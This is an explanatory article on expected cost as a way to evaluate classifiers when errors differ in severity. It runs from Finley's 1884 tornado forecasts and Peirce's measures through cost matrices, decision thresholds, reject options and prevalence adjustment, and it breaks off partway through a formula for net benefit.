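# Expected cost: judging classifiers and generative models when errors are not equally bad

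## Decisions, outcomes and losses

Expected cost is the average cost, per case, of a system's decisions. People use it to judge classifiers when some mistakes do more harm than others. A classifier assigns each case to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for a scan. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Meteorologists and medical statisticians have long used versions of it, and researchers now apply it to language models, the systems behind chatbots. The usual alternative is accuracy, the share of cases that a system gets right. Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, so a system can score very well on it and still be of little use.

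### Finley's tornado forecasts

A well-documented early case comes from the weather. In 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. From March to May he had forecast, normally twice a day, whether or not conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured a tornado over the next several hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the dispute that followed, pools the results into four counts:

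| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. But a forecaster who always predicted "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. The geologist G. K. Gilbert made this point in print within two months. An earlier letter to *Science*, signed only "G", put it more rudely: "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G was Gilbert.

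A table that compares a system's outputs with what happened is a *confusion matrix*. The 72 tornadoes that Finley forecast but that never came are *false positives*, or false alarms. The 23 tornadoes he did not forecast are *false negatives*, or misses. The *prevalence* of a class is its share of all cases, which for tornadoes is 51 out of 2,803, or 1.8%. This low prevalence causes the trouble, because all but 28 of Finley's correct forecasts were of no tornado. Gilbert's first remedy was to leave the correct forecasts of no tornado out of the count, which cut Finley's score to 28 out of 123, or 23%.

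The logician and philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce answered late in the same year with a two-page note in *Science*, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. It gives two measures, and the difference between them matters for what follows.

For the first, Peirce imagined that an infallible witness makes some fraction *i* of the forecasts and an ignorant witness makes the rest, calling "tornado" at a fixed rate *j* whatever the weather. When a tornado is coming, the pair forecasts one at the rate *i* + (1 − *i*)*j*. When none is coming, only the ignorant witness ever calls one, so the rate is (1 − *i*)*j*. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves *i*. For Finley that is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. Someone who always gives the same forecast scores zero, so the measure correctly ranks Finley higher. But it also implicitly weights hits against false alarms.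 One more hit raises the score by 1/51 and one more false alarm lowers it by 1/2,752, so a hit counts for as much as 54 false alarms. Nobody chose that weight, which is just the ratio of quiet cases to tornadoes.

Peirce's second measure brings the price into the open. Let each hit bring a profit *p* and each false alarm a loss *l*. The average profit per forecast, as Rárosi, Boda and colleagues (2019), in *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, write it, is

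(*p* × true positives − *l* × false positives) / number of cases.

For Finley this comes to (28*p* − 72*l*)/2,803. Never forecasting a tornado yields zero, so Finley's forecasts were worth having if the gain from a hit, *p*, was more than 72/28, or about 2.6, times the loss from a false alarm, *l*. Tornado warnings plausibly meet that condition, but forecasts of light rain with the same record might not.

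Murphy thinks this was quite possibly the first analytical treatment of what a weather forecast is worth. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) identifies Peirce's profit as the basis of "net benefit", a measure that medical statisticians use for diagnostic models. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* (Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI for breast screening, also traces the formula back to Peirce. Peirce saw that the problem becomes harder with more than two possible answers, because one would then have to assign "relative values or measures to the different kinds of mistakes". He wrote that he had a solution but did not print it.

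A *cost matrix* lists the cost of each decision under each true class. The *expected cost* is the sum of these costs, each multiplied by the share of cases with that decision and true class.

### States, acts and losses

Peirce's formula combines a forecast with the decision someone makes in response to it, and the two are better kept separate. Finley's output was a statement about the weather, and the profit or loss came later, from what somebody did about it. The *true class* is the state of the world, here tornado or no tornado, which nobody controls. The *decision* is what a person or system does before finding out the true class. The possible decisions need not match the classes, or even be equal in number. For example, a doctor whose patient either has a disease or does not can treat the patient, send them home or order another test. Each cost depends on both the decision and the true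 class, as when a patient who has the disease is sent home, and costs differ from one person to the next. The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen argued in 1893, in a paper that Murphy summarises, that forecasts with the same success rate could have quite different value for different people.

Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) helped turn this into a general theory. Wald treated testing a hypothesis or estimating a quantity as a choice among acts, with a loss for each combination of act and true state. He compared rules for choosing an act by their average loss in each state. This comparison may not identify a single best rule, because one rule may do better if a tornado is coming and another if it is not. Wald's best-known solution was to pick the rule whose highest average loss in any state is lowest.

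In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage set out a short list of consistency conditions on a person's preferences among acts. He proved that anyone who satisfies them behaves as if they had given each state a probability and each consequence a value, and then picked the act with the highest average value. People often break these conditions, sometimes even after careful thought, so the theorem works better as a standard for choosing than as a description of how people choose.

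In terms of losses, the rule needs a list of possible states, a list of available acts and a loss for each pair. For a case about which one knows *x*,

expected loss of act *a* = sum over states *s* of P(*s* given *x*) × loss(*a*, *s*),

and one takes the act for which this is lowest. The probability in the formula is the *posterior probability*, meaning the probability of the state given what one knows about the case. Finley's table shows how it differs from prevalence. Before any forecast, the chance of a tornado in a given district and period was 1.8%. After a forecast of "tornado" it was 28 out of 100, and after "no tornado" it was 23 out of 2,703, or 0.85%.

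*One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) states the same rule and concludes from it that a prediction never has negative value to someone who uses the true posterior and chooses the best act, because ignoring the prediction is always an option. But people who just obey each forecast can end up worse off than if they had never seen one.

A classifier fits this scheme easily because its designers fix the list of outputs in advance, but a language model has no such list of answers. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable parameters, which its developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again until the answer is finished. The answer to a multiple-choice question can still serve as a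 class label, but other answers are free text of any length. Two differently worded answers may mean the same thing, and one answer may contain five true statements and a dangerous one. A classifier's probability is meant to be the probability that the case belongs to a class, whereas a language model's is the probability that a token comes next, which is not the probability that the finished answer is true.

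### Paying for protection

The smallest interesting problem has two states and two acts. Meteorologists have studied one version of it so much that it has a name, the cost-loss model. A user can pay *C* to protect against some bad weather. If the user does not pay and the weather comes, the loss is *L*, which is larger than *C*. The table of expenses, as CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value*, a guide from an Australian weather and climate research centre, sets it out, is short:

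| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | *C* | *C* |
| Do not protect | *L* | 0 |

Let *P* be the posterior probability of the event. Protecting costs *C* whether or not the event happens. Doing nothing costs *L* with probability *P*, so *PL* on average. The user should therefore protect when *PL* is greater than *C*, that is, when *P* exceeds *C*/*L*. Somebody who can avert a loss of 1,000 for 100 should act at any probability above 10%, even though at 11% the event will most likely not happen.

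To apply the rule to Finley's counts, suppose a relief service loses 1,000 if a tornado strikes a district while its crews are off duty, and can avoid this loss by paying for a standby. If it follows Finley's forecasts, it pays for 100 standbys and suffers 23 full losses. The table gives the expected cost per forecast at three standby prices.

| Policy | Accuracy | Standby costs 5 | Standby costs 100 | Standby costs 400 |
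|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Finley's forecasts | 96.6% | 8.38 | 11.77 | 22.48 |
| Never stand by | 98.2% | 18.19 | 18.19 | 18.19 |
| Always stand by | 1.8% | 5.00 | 100.00 | 400.00 |

Each policy is the cheapest in one column, including the one that is "wrong" more than 98% of the time. At the middle price, following Finley's forecasts costs 0.65 times as much as the best policy that ignores them, a ratio known as *normalised expected cost*. Following Finley is the cheapest of the three policies when *C*/*L* is between 0.0085 and 0.28, the two posterior probabilities given earlier. Below 0.0085, the risk justifies a standby even after a forecast of "no tornado", and above 0.28 it does not justify one even after a forecast of "tornado".

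Nichols had made the same basic point by 1890, in a paper that Murphy quotes at length. He wrote that a probability too low to justify an ordinary weather prediction might well justify a tornado warning, because "It is not simply the likelihood of the event but its relative importance" that should decide.

A yes-or-no forecast therefore serves some users badly, because its issuer has chosen one threshold for everyone. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) measured how much this matters. An ensemble forecast runs the same weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the fraction of runs in which an event occurs gives a rough probability. The study compared a 14-run ensemble with a single, more detailed run that took about as much computing, over April to June 1999, and calculated the savings for users with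 every ratio of cost to loss. One day ahead, the ensemble was better for most users, except those with ratios between roughly 0.2 and 0.5. Beyond four days, it was better for all of them. The users were hypothetical and the "event" was a pressure-level reading in a given range, so these are potential rather than actual savings. Zhu and colleagues also allow for damage that no precaution prevents. The user bears that part either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and the threshold becomes *C* divided by the preventable part of the loss.

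The rule is only as good as the probabilities it uses. A forecaster has good *calibration* when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Raw ensembles often fail this test. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, half the runs predict an event that occurs only 40% of the time in the long run. A user who can avert a loss of 1,000 for 450 would act on the 50% forecast, paying 450 to save 400 on average. A user who can avert the same loss for 200 would protect at either probability, so the error does no harm. When there are only two possible actions, a wrong probability does harm only if it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. When the user chooses how much to do, such as how many crews to call up, small errors do cause losses, but these are small. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*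 (2023) shows that they shrink with the square of the error.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A forecast of a 1.8% chance of a tornado for every district and every period of Finley's experiment would have matched the overall frequency, but it would not have helped the relief service decide when to stand by. When the stakes vary, matching the overall frequency is also not enough to predict the total loss. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that people can predict their total gain or loss correctly if the forecasts get the number of events right separately for each level of stakes. Suppose that a forecaster gives every district a 10% chance, and that tornadoes strike 20% of the crowded districts and none of the empty ones. If there are as many crowded districts as empty ones, the forecast is right on average. But if all the damage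 happens in the crowded districts, the predicted cost is half the actual cost.

The losses are harder to obtain than the probabilities. Zhu and colleagues concede that some losses, above all loss of life, do not translate into dollars. But the rule needs only the ratio of the losses. Any problem with two acts and two states similarly reduces to a single *decision threshold*, the probability above which one should act. Someone who cannot put a dollar value on being caught unprotected by a tornado may still be able to say how many needless standbys they would accept to avoid it once. If the answer is 49, their threshold is one in 50.

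## What makes a cost matrix coherent, and the decision rule it implies

With two acts and two states, the ratio of the losses determines the threshold. In practice, people usually write out the whole table of costs first, and they can make mistakes in it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out the conditions such a table must satisfy and the decisions it implies. Software manuals for building classifiers still cite his formula.

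### Conditions on the matrix

For two classes the cost matrix has four entries. In Elkan's notation the first index is the prediction and the second is the truth, with 1 standing for the positive class (usually the rare one that people want to detect):

| | Truly negative | Truly positive |
|---|---|---|
| Predict negative | *c*₀₀ | *c*₀₁ |
| Predict positive | *c*₁₀ | *c*₁₁ |

Elkan's two "reasonableness" conditions are that a wrong prediction costs more than a right one, whichever class is true, so *c*₁₀ must exceed *c*₀₀ and *c*₀₁ must exceed *c*₁₁. If the first condition fails and the second holds, a positive prediction never costs more than a negative one, and the cheapest policy is to call every case positive. Perello Nieto gives an example in *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making*. Predicting the first class costs 0 if it is right and 0.4 if it is wrong, while predicting the second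 costs 0.5 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Under these costs, predicting the first class always costs less, even when the second class is certain. Elkan leaves the case where both conditions fail to the reader. A positive prediction is then best when the positive class is *unlikely*, which probably means that somebody has swapped the row labels.

The same check works for any number of classes. In Elkan's usage, one row of the matrix dominates another if its cost is at least as high in every column, whereas decision theorists normally use "dominates" for the better option. There is never a reason to choose a dominating row. A cost matrix for ten diseases may therefore contain a diagnosis that no patient would ever receive, because of a fault in the costs rather than in the classifier.

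Multiplying every entry of a cost matrix by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every entry, leaves every decision unchanged. The expected cost of a prediction is a weighted average of the entries in its row, with weights that sum to 1. If every entry *c* becomes *kc* + *m*, with *k* > 0, every expected cost *E* becomes *kE* + *m*, so the same prediction still has the lowest expected cost. Multiplying changes the units, for example from euros to cents. Adding changes the baseline for measuring costs, so a matrix can include benefits as negative costs.

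### The two-class threshold

Let *p* be the posterior probability of the positive class. A positive prediction has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*₁₀ + *pc*₁₁, and a negative one (1 − *p*)*c*₀₀ + *pc*₀₁. The positive prediction is at least as good when the first sum is no larger than the second. Putting the terms in 1 − *p* on one side and the terms in *p* on the other gives

(1 − *p*)(*c*₁₀ − *c*₀₀) ≤ *p*(*c*₀₁ − *c*₁₁).

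The first difference of costs is what a false positive adds to the cost of the right answer, and the second is what a false negative adds. Call them *A* and *B*. The reasonableness conditions guarantee that both are positive. The inequality is then (1 − *p*)*A* ≤ *pB*, or *A* ≤ *p*(*A* + *B*), so one should predict the positive class when

*p* ≥ *A* / (*A* + *B*).

Suppose a false negative costs nine times as much as a false positive and correct predictions cost nothing. Then *A* = 1, *B* = 9 and the threshold is 1/10. At *p* = 0.1, both predictions cost 0.9 on average. At *p* = 0.2, predicting positive costs 0.8 on average and predicting negative costs 1.8, so one should predict positive even though the case is four times as likely to be negative. The cost-loss rule for weather is a special case in which protection costs *C* whether or not the bad weather comes, so *A* = *C*, *B* = *L* −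 *C* and the threshold is *C*/*L*.

Very different cost matrices can share a threshold. Perello Nieto takes a matrix with costs of −2 and −7 for right answers and 13 and 3 for wrong ones, adds 7 to every cost, and divides by 20. The new costs are 0.25 and 0 for right answers and 1 and 0.5 for wrong ones. The threshold for predicting the first class is 0.8 for both matrices.

Ordinary training methods aim at accuracy, so a classifier that outputs only labels in effect uses a threshold of 0.5. One way to move the threshold to 0.1 is to keep all the positive training examples and reduce the weight of each negative one to a ninth (0.1/0.9) of its former value. Elkan proved the general formula for this reweighting, but recommended training on the data as they come and applying the threshold to the predicted probabilities afterwards. He argued that changing the balance of classes has little effect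 on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn.

### The German credit matrix

Elkan's main example of an incoherent matrix comes with a data set that people still use to teach the subject. Hofmann (1994), in *German Credit dataset*, describes 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks, 700 of them good. The cost matrix, with the rows read as a bank's decisions, is:

| | Customer would default | Customer would repay |
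|---|---|---|
| Refuse the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Grant the loan | 5 | 0 |

Hofmann's one-line justification is that it is worse to class a bad customer as good than a good one as bad. Elkan objected that a refused customer neither brings the bank money nor costs it any, whether or not that customer would have repaid. The two entries in the top row, which covers refusals, should therefore be equal, but they differ because the matrix measures costs from two baselines. The 5 is money lost compared with making no loan, and the 1 is profit missed compared with making a good loan.

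Elkan tested this on two groups of four customers. In the first, the bank refuses one defaulter and one good customer, and grants loans to one defaulter and one good customer. It loses 5 on the defaulter's loan and earns 1 on the other, so it ends up 4 worse off. In the second, all four customers receive loans and repay them, which leaves the bank 4 better off. The true difference between the groups is 8, but Hofmann's matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6.

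The mistake does not change any decision. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show that adding a constant to a single *column* of the matrix does not affect the best prediction, a stronger property than Elkan's. The constant cancels because *A* and *B* are each differences within a column. Subtracting 1 from the "would repay" column turns Hofmann's matrix into correct cash accounting, with 0 for any refusal, 5 for a default and −1 for a repaid loan. The threshold for refusing is 1/6 with either matrix.

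Comparisons between systems on the same customers also remain valid. The faulty column adds 1 for every customer who would repay, whatever the bank does, so every system's total rises by the same amount. In Elkan's test, the first group has two such customers and the second has four, which accounts for the missing 2.

Ratios of expected costs depend on the baseline from which costs are measured. Suppose one model refuses 100 of the 700 good customers and grants loans to 100 of the 300 bad ones, while a second refuses 200 good customers and grants loans to only 60 bad ones. By Hofmann's matrix they cost 600 and 500, so the second looks a sixth cheaper. In cash they earn 100 and 200, so the second is twice as profitable. Normalised expected cost is also a ratio, so it depends on the baseline too. In the cash version the best fixed decision is to refuse everyone, which costs 0, so the normalised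 cost is undefined. The baseline matters even with a coherent matrix. With standbys at 100, the relief service that followed Finley's forecasts paid 0.65 times as much as the best fixed policy. The ratio falls to 0.61 if we subtract from both costs the 100 that the service would have paid for each of the 51 tornadoes even with perfect forecasts.

Comparisons across populations are also misleading. If they make no mistakes, a branch where 900 of 1,000 applicants would repay and a branch where 500 of 1,000 would repay both have a cost of 0, but the first earns 900 and the second earns 500.

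Hofmann's matrix does make sense as a table of *regret*, the extra cost compared with making the best decision every time. With perfect decisions for the first group, the bank would have earned 2 instead of losing 4, a regret of 6, while the second bank has no regret. These regrets match the matrix's totals, but the numbers are misleading if read as changes in the bank's assets.

scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page in the manual of a widely used machine-learning library, still works with this matrix and shows a more serious problem. It gives the theoretical threshold as 1/5, which is the ratio of the two costs; Elkan's formula gives 1/6. It then trains a model and tests it on a quarter of the customers, 250 people of whom 175 are good. At the default threshold of 0.5 the errors cost 232, which is worse than refusing all 250 people, at 175.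 A search over thresholds on the training data settled on 0.02, and the cost fell to 134. That is far below 1/6. If the best cut-off really is near 0.02, people to whom the model gives a 2% chance of default must in fact default about one time in six. The search had only 750 customers to go on, so 0.02 is itself a rough estimate, but a correct matrix plainly does not help much when the probabilities are this far out.

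### Costs that vary from case to case

A single matrix gives every false negative the same cost, but a missed payment fraud costs roughly the amount of the transaction. Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, give each transaction its own matrix. Flagging a transaction costs a fixed fee for investigating it and contacting the card holder, whether or not it is fraudulent. Letting a fraud through costs the amount *a*, and letting a legitimate payment through costs nothing. This is the cost-loss model again, so the threshold is the fee divided by *a*.

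If a check costs €10, the threshold probability of fraud for a €1,000 payment is 1%. At a 10% chance of fraud, letting the payment through costs €100 on average, so the bank should flag it. For a €50 payment the threshold is 20%, so the bank should let it through at the same 10% risk. The bank should never flag a payment below €10, because the check costs more than the payment.

When costs vary from case to case, the confusion matrix is not enough to judge a system. Two fraud detectors may each miss ten frauds, but one misses payments of €5 and the other payments of €5,000. To get the expected cost, one has to average the cost of each decision over all cases.

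How much the varying threshold gains in practice is less clear. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial from a software company, uses a public set of 284,807 card payments made over two days, 492 of them fraudulent. Its matrix implies thresholds from about 0.33 for the smallest payments down to 0.02 for the largest. On the half of the data held back for testing, the profits were:

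| Policy | Profit |
|---|---|
| Accept every payment | €216,525 |
| Model, threshold 0.5 | €235,235 |
| Model, threshold set by payment size | €237,032 |
| Model, one threshold tuned on the training data (0.03) | €238,123 |
| Recalibrated model, threshold set by payment size | €238,588 |
| Perfect knowledge | €251,032 |

With true posterior probabilities, no rule could have a lower average cost than a threshold set by payment size. Here that threshold did worse than a single tuned one until Probabl recalibrated the model, after which it did better by €465. The test half contains only 246 frauds, so catching one more large fraud could produce a gap of that size. Most of the improvement came from using a model at all.

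### Decisions that are not classes

An option that matches no class, such as ordering another test, adds a row to the cost matrix. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, gives the example of a scan for a brain tumour. Some invented costs show when more tests are worth ordering:

| | Tumour | No tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Send home | 100 | 0 |
| More tests | 15 | 5 |
| Surgery | 10 | 30 |

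The entries for "more tests" have to cover the tests themselves, the delay and whatever goes wrong afterwards. If the probability of a tumour is *p*, sending the patient home costs 100*p* on average, testing costs 5 + 10*p* and surgery costs 30 − 20*p*. Sending the patient home is cheapest when *p* is below about 0.06, surgery is cheapest when *p* is above about 0.83, and testing is cheapest in between. If the doctor already knew whether there was a tumour, one of the other two options would always cost less than testing, but without that knowledge testing has the lowest expected cost for most values of *p*. If testing weren't available, the doctor would send the patient home when *p* was below 0.25 and operate when it was above.

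The best-known case is the option of not answering. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to work by C. K. Chow in 1957, and Chow gave the general theory in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer 0, and a rejection *c*, whatever the true class. The expected cost of answering with class *y* is then the probability that *y* is wrong, 1 − P(*y* given *x*). The best answer is therefore the most probable class, and its expected cost is 1 minus the highest posterior probability. Chow's rule is to reject when this cost is at least *c*, which means when the highest posterior probability is at most 1 − *c*.

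With two classes and *c* = 0.2, the system answers "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and rejects the cases in between. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, and use this to avoid estimating probabilities. They train two ordinary classifiers, one for a threshold of 0.2 (misses four times as costly as false alarms) and one for a threshold of 0.8 (the reverse), and reject the cases on which the two disagree.

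If a wrong answer costs 1 and a correct one costs 0, rejecting is useful in a two-class problem only when it costs less than 0.5, because picking the likelier class is wrong at most half the time. A higher rejection cost need not produce a dominating row in Elkan's sense. For example, a rejection that costs 0.6 costs less than either wrong answer but is never the best choice. With ten classes, the most probable class may have a posterior of only 0.1, so rejecting can be the best choice at any cost below 0.9.

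Chow also showed how to calculate a system's error rate from how often it rejects. Suppose that lowering *c* from 0.21 to 0.20 makes it reject another 100 cases out of 10,000. Each of those had a 20% to 21% chance of error, so about 20 of them would have been mistakes. Adding up such steps gives the error rate without checking any answers, as long as the posterior probabilities are right. If they are wrong, Chow's rule is no longer the best one. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that separate thresholds for each class did better than Chow's single threshold in classifying remote-sensing images. Chow's cost matrix also applies to a language model that may say "I don't know", although the cost of that reply depends on what the user does next.

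### Where the numbers come from

Ferrer advises setting costs in consultation with experts in the task, and Probabl says to involve "business stakeholders". Both are sensible, but they leave a lot of room. Four of the works above publish costs for the same problem, deciding whether to stop a card payment, and one can compute the threshold each implies for a payment of 100 dollars or euros:

| Source of the costs | Extra cost of stopping a legitimate payment | Extra cost of letting a fraud through | Threshold |
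|---|---|---|---|
| Elkan | 22 | 120 | 15.5% |
| Höppner and colleagues (fee of 10) | 10 | 90 | 10.0% |
| Probabl | 12 | 120 | 9.1% |
| scikit-learn | 7 | 150 | 4.5% |

All four are illustrations, not measurements. The highest threshold is more than three times the lowest, and most of that difference comes from guesses about how much a blocked customer minds and how much good it does to stop a fraudster. Fraud Detection Handbook's *Cost-sensitive learning* lists other effects that are hard to price, such as further fraud on the same card and damage to the company's reputation, which can follow from either kind of mistake.

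Someone also has to decide whose costs go into the table. The German credit matrix includes only the bank's costs. A person who is refused a loan they would have repaid also loses something, perhaps a car or a business. If that loss were worth 4 on the bank's scale, the extra cost of a wrong refusal would rise from 1 to 5, and the threshold for refusing would rise from 1/6 to 1/2. The bank would then lend to many people it now turns away, with no change in the model or in anyone's chance of defaulting. Höppner and colleagues note that a cost matrix could include the friction a card holder experiences, but the bank decides whether it does.

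### Harms on one scale

Some people object that not all errors can be compared on one scale. A fee and a fraud can be compared because both are sums of money, but a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy are different in kind, and on this view there is no answer to how many unnecessary biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer. These critics reject the assumption in Savage's theorem that a person can rank any two acts, which goes further than saying the number is hard to find.

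Acting on a fixed threshold implies a cost ratio, even if nobody has stated one. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) notes that for a calibrated model the best threshold is the relative cost. A threshold of *t* is therefore right for someone who considers a miss (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. A clinic that orders a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 3% behaves as if a missed cancer were about 32 times as bad as a needless biopsy.

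The same holds for rules that seem to avoid costs. Instead of giving rejection a cost, a designer can require a system to answer as many cases as possible while making errors on at most, say, 2% of those it answers. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) describes this approach and another that limits how often the system may abstain. An earlier paper, *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (Franc and Prusa), proved that the first approach has the same class of optimal strategies as Chow's, and gave the formula that links the error target to the cost of rejection. But the implied cost depends on the cases. A hospital with easy scans may meet the 2% target without rejecting anything, while one with hard scans has to reject many, so the same target implies different rejection costs at the two hospitals.

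The reply is weaker than it may seem. We can infer a cost ratio from a threshold only if the probabilities are right. Anyone who inferred it from scikit-learn's tuned threshold of 0.02 would conclude that a default is 49 times as bad as a lost customer, when the manual had set the ratio at 5. Shortages can also affect a threshold. If a hospital can do only ten biopsies a day, its cut-off depends on the length of the queue, so we can infer little from it about how its doctors weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy. People can also act as if two harms had a fixed ratio without believing that they do.

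A better argument for a common ratio is that using different ratios can cause more of both harms than necessary. Suppose one clinic treats everyone whose chance of an illness is above 10%, and another treats everyone above 1%. The first has 100 patients at 9%, whom it leaves untreated, so it misses 9 who are ill. The second has 100 patients at 2%, whom it treats, 98 of them needlessly. If the clinics instead treated the first group and not the second, there would be 91 needless treatments instead of 98, and 2 missed illnesses instead of 9. Both totals improve, however many needless treatments a missed illness is worth. But the two ill people in the second group would lose a treatment they now get, so someone who cares about who bears the harm, as well as how much there is, could still object.

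## Comparing classifiers when the costs are known

Once a bank or a hospital has fixed its costs, it can compare classifiers with a labelled test set and some arithmetic. Take a test set of 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, and two classifiers:

| | Positives found | Misses | False alarms | Negatives cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 60 | 40 | 18 | 882 |
| Classifier B | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 |

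A makes 58 errors and B makes 100, so A has the higher accuracy, 94.2% against 90%. A also has the higher F1, 0.67 against 0.64. F1 is a popular score that combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of positives the system finds.

### The average cost on a test set

Ferrer defines the expected cost of a system on a test set as the plain average of what its decisions cost:

expected cost = (1/*N*) × sum over all cases of cost(true class, decision).

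If the cost depends only on the true class and the decision, the counts in the confusion matrix are enough to calculate this average. If a miss costs 10, a false alarm 1 and a correct decision nothing, A costs (40 × 10 + 18 × 1)/1,000 = 0.418 per case and B costs (10 × 10 + 90 × 1)/1,000 = 0.19. B costs less than half as much as A, even though it makes 100 errors and A makes 58.

Choosing between A and B does not require exact costs. B avoids 30 of A's misses but raises 72 more false alarms, so it has the lower expected cost whenever a miss costs more than 72/30 = 2.4 times as much as a false alarm. Two doctors who put this ratio at 5 and 50 should therefore both choose B.

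Ferrer divides a system's expected cost by that of the best fixed decision, because a figure such as 0.19 does not show by itself whether the system is any good. The result is the normalised expected cost. Here, never raising an alarm would cost 1.0 per case and always raising one would cost 0.9, so the divisor is 0.9. The normalised cost is 0.46 for A and 0.21 for B. A value above 1 means that the system does worse than the fixed decision. Ferrer takes this as a sign that something has gone wrong in the decision stage, because if a system produces usable scores, its threshold can always be moved until it does at least as well as the fixed decision. Setting the cost of correct decisions to zero also measures every cost from the same baseline, which avoids the problem with ratios that the German credit matrix caused.

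### Using the prevalence of the place where the system will work

The same average has a second form, which separates what belongs to the classifier from what belongs to the population:

expected cost = sum over classes *i* and decisions *j* of cost(*i*, *j*) × prevalence(*i*) × rate(*i*, *j*),

where rate(*i*, *j*) is the share of class-*i* cases for which the system makes decision *j*. With two classes and free correct decisions, this is the cost of a miss times the prevalence times the miss rate, plus the cost of a false alarm times the share of negatives times the false-alarm rate. A misses 40% of positives and raises a false alarm on 2% of negatives. For B both rates are 10%.

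The prevalence in a test set is often an accident of how the data were collected. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, describe medical studies in which doctors supply data on the patients they have and researchers add healthy controls, so the number of controls determines the prevalence. But each error rate is calculated from only one class, so adding controls does not change the expected miss rate. We can therefore keep the measured error rates and use the real population's prevalence in the formula.

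The alternative is to change the test set to get the right mix, which wastes data. Reducing the prevalence in the 1,000 cases to 1% would mean discarding 91 of the 100 positives and estimating each classifier's miss rate from the remaining nine. Repeating the negatives so that each appears eleven times would also give 1%, but the copies would add no information.

Suppose that A and B are to work where 1% of cases are positive, with the same costs as before.

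| | Cost per case at 10% prevalence | Cost per case at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.418 | 0.060 |
| Classifier B | 0.190 | 0.109 |
| Never raise an alarm | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| Always raise an alarm | 0.900 | 0.990 |

At a prevalence of 1%, A now has the lower expected cost, and B is worse than never raising an alarm, with a normalised cost of 1.09. When a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, an alarm is worth acting on only if it has at least a 1/11 (9.1%) chance of being real. Only 8.3% of B's alarms are real, compared with 23% of A's, so B's are not worth acting on. The cost ratio at which the two systems break even has risen from 2.4 to 26.4. If the cost ratio stays at 10, B has the lower expected cost wherever the prevalence is above about 2.6%.

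Ferrer shows that, in a two-class problem, the normalised cost depends on the costs and the prevalence only through the product of the cost ratio and the odds of a positive case. If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm and the prevalence is 10%, the normalised cost is therefore the same as if a miss costs 110 times as much and the prevalence is 1%.

All this assumes that the error rates are the same in the new population, which is not always true. If the positives in the test set are hospital patients with large tumours, the classifier will have a higher miss rate in a screening programme that looks for small ones, and adjusting the prevalence will not correct for that. The error rates also change if the operator moves the threshold, which they should do if they know that positives have become rarer.

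### The costs inside accuracy, balanced error and net benefit

Accuracy is 1 minus the expected cost when every error costs 1. It is also the mean of the success rates on the two classes, weighted by prevalence (*Performance metrics in machine learning*, 2026). A's accuracy of 94.2% is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 98%, so nearly all of it comes from negatives.

People often try to correct for this with the *balanced error rate*, the plain average of the error rates on each class. It is 21% for A and 10% for B, so it reverses the ranking. Ferrer shows that it too is an expected cost, in which the cost of an error is inversely proportional to the prevalence of the true class. With 100 positives and 900 negatives, a miss counts as much as nine false alarms. Peirce's first measure of Finley's forecasts weights errors the same way, since it equals 1 minus twice the balanced error rate. If the test set had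 a prevalence of 1%, a miss would count as much as 99 false alarms, and B would still have the lower balanced error rate, although A has a much lower expected cost when a miss is 10 times as costly as a false alarm.

*Net benefit*, the medical version of Peirce's profit formula, sets the gain from a hit at 1:

true positives/*N* − (*t*/(1 − *t*)) × false positives/*N*,

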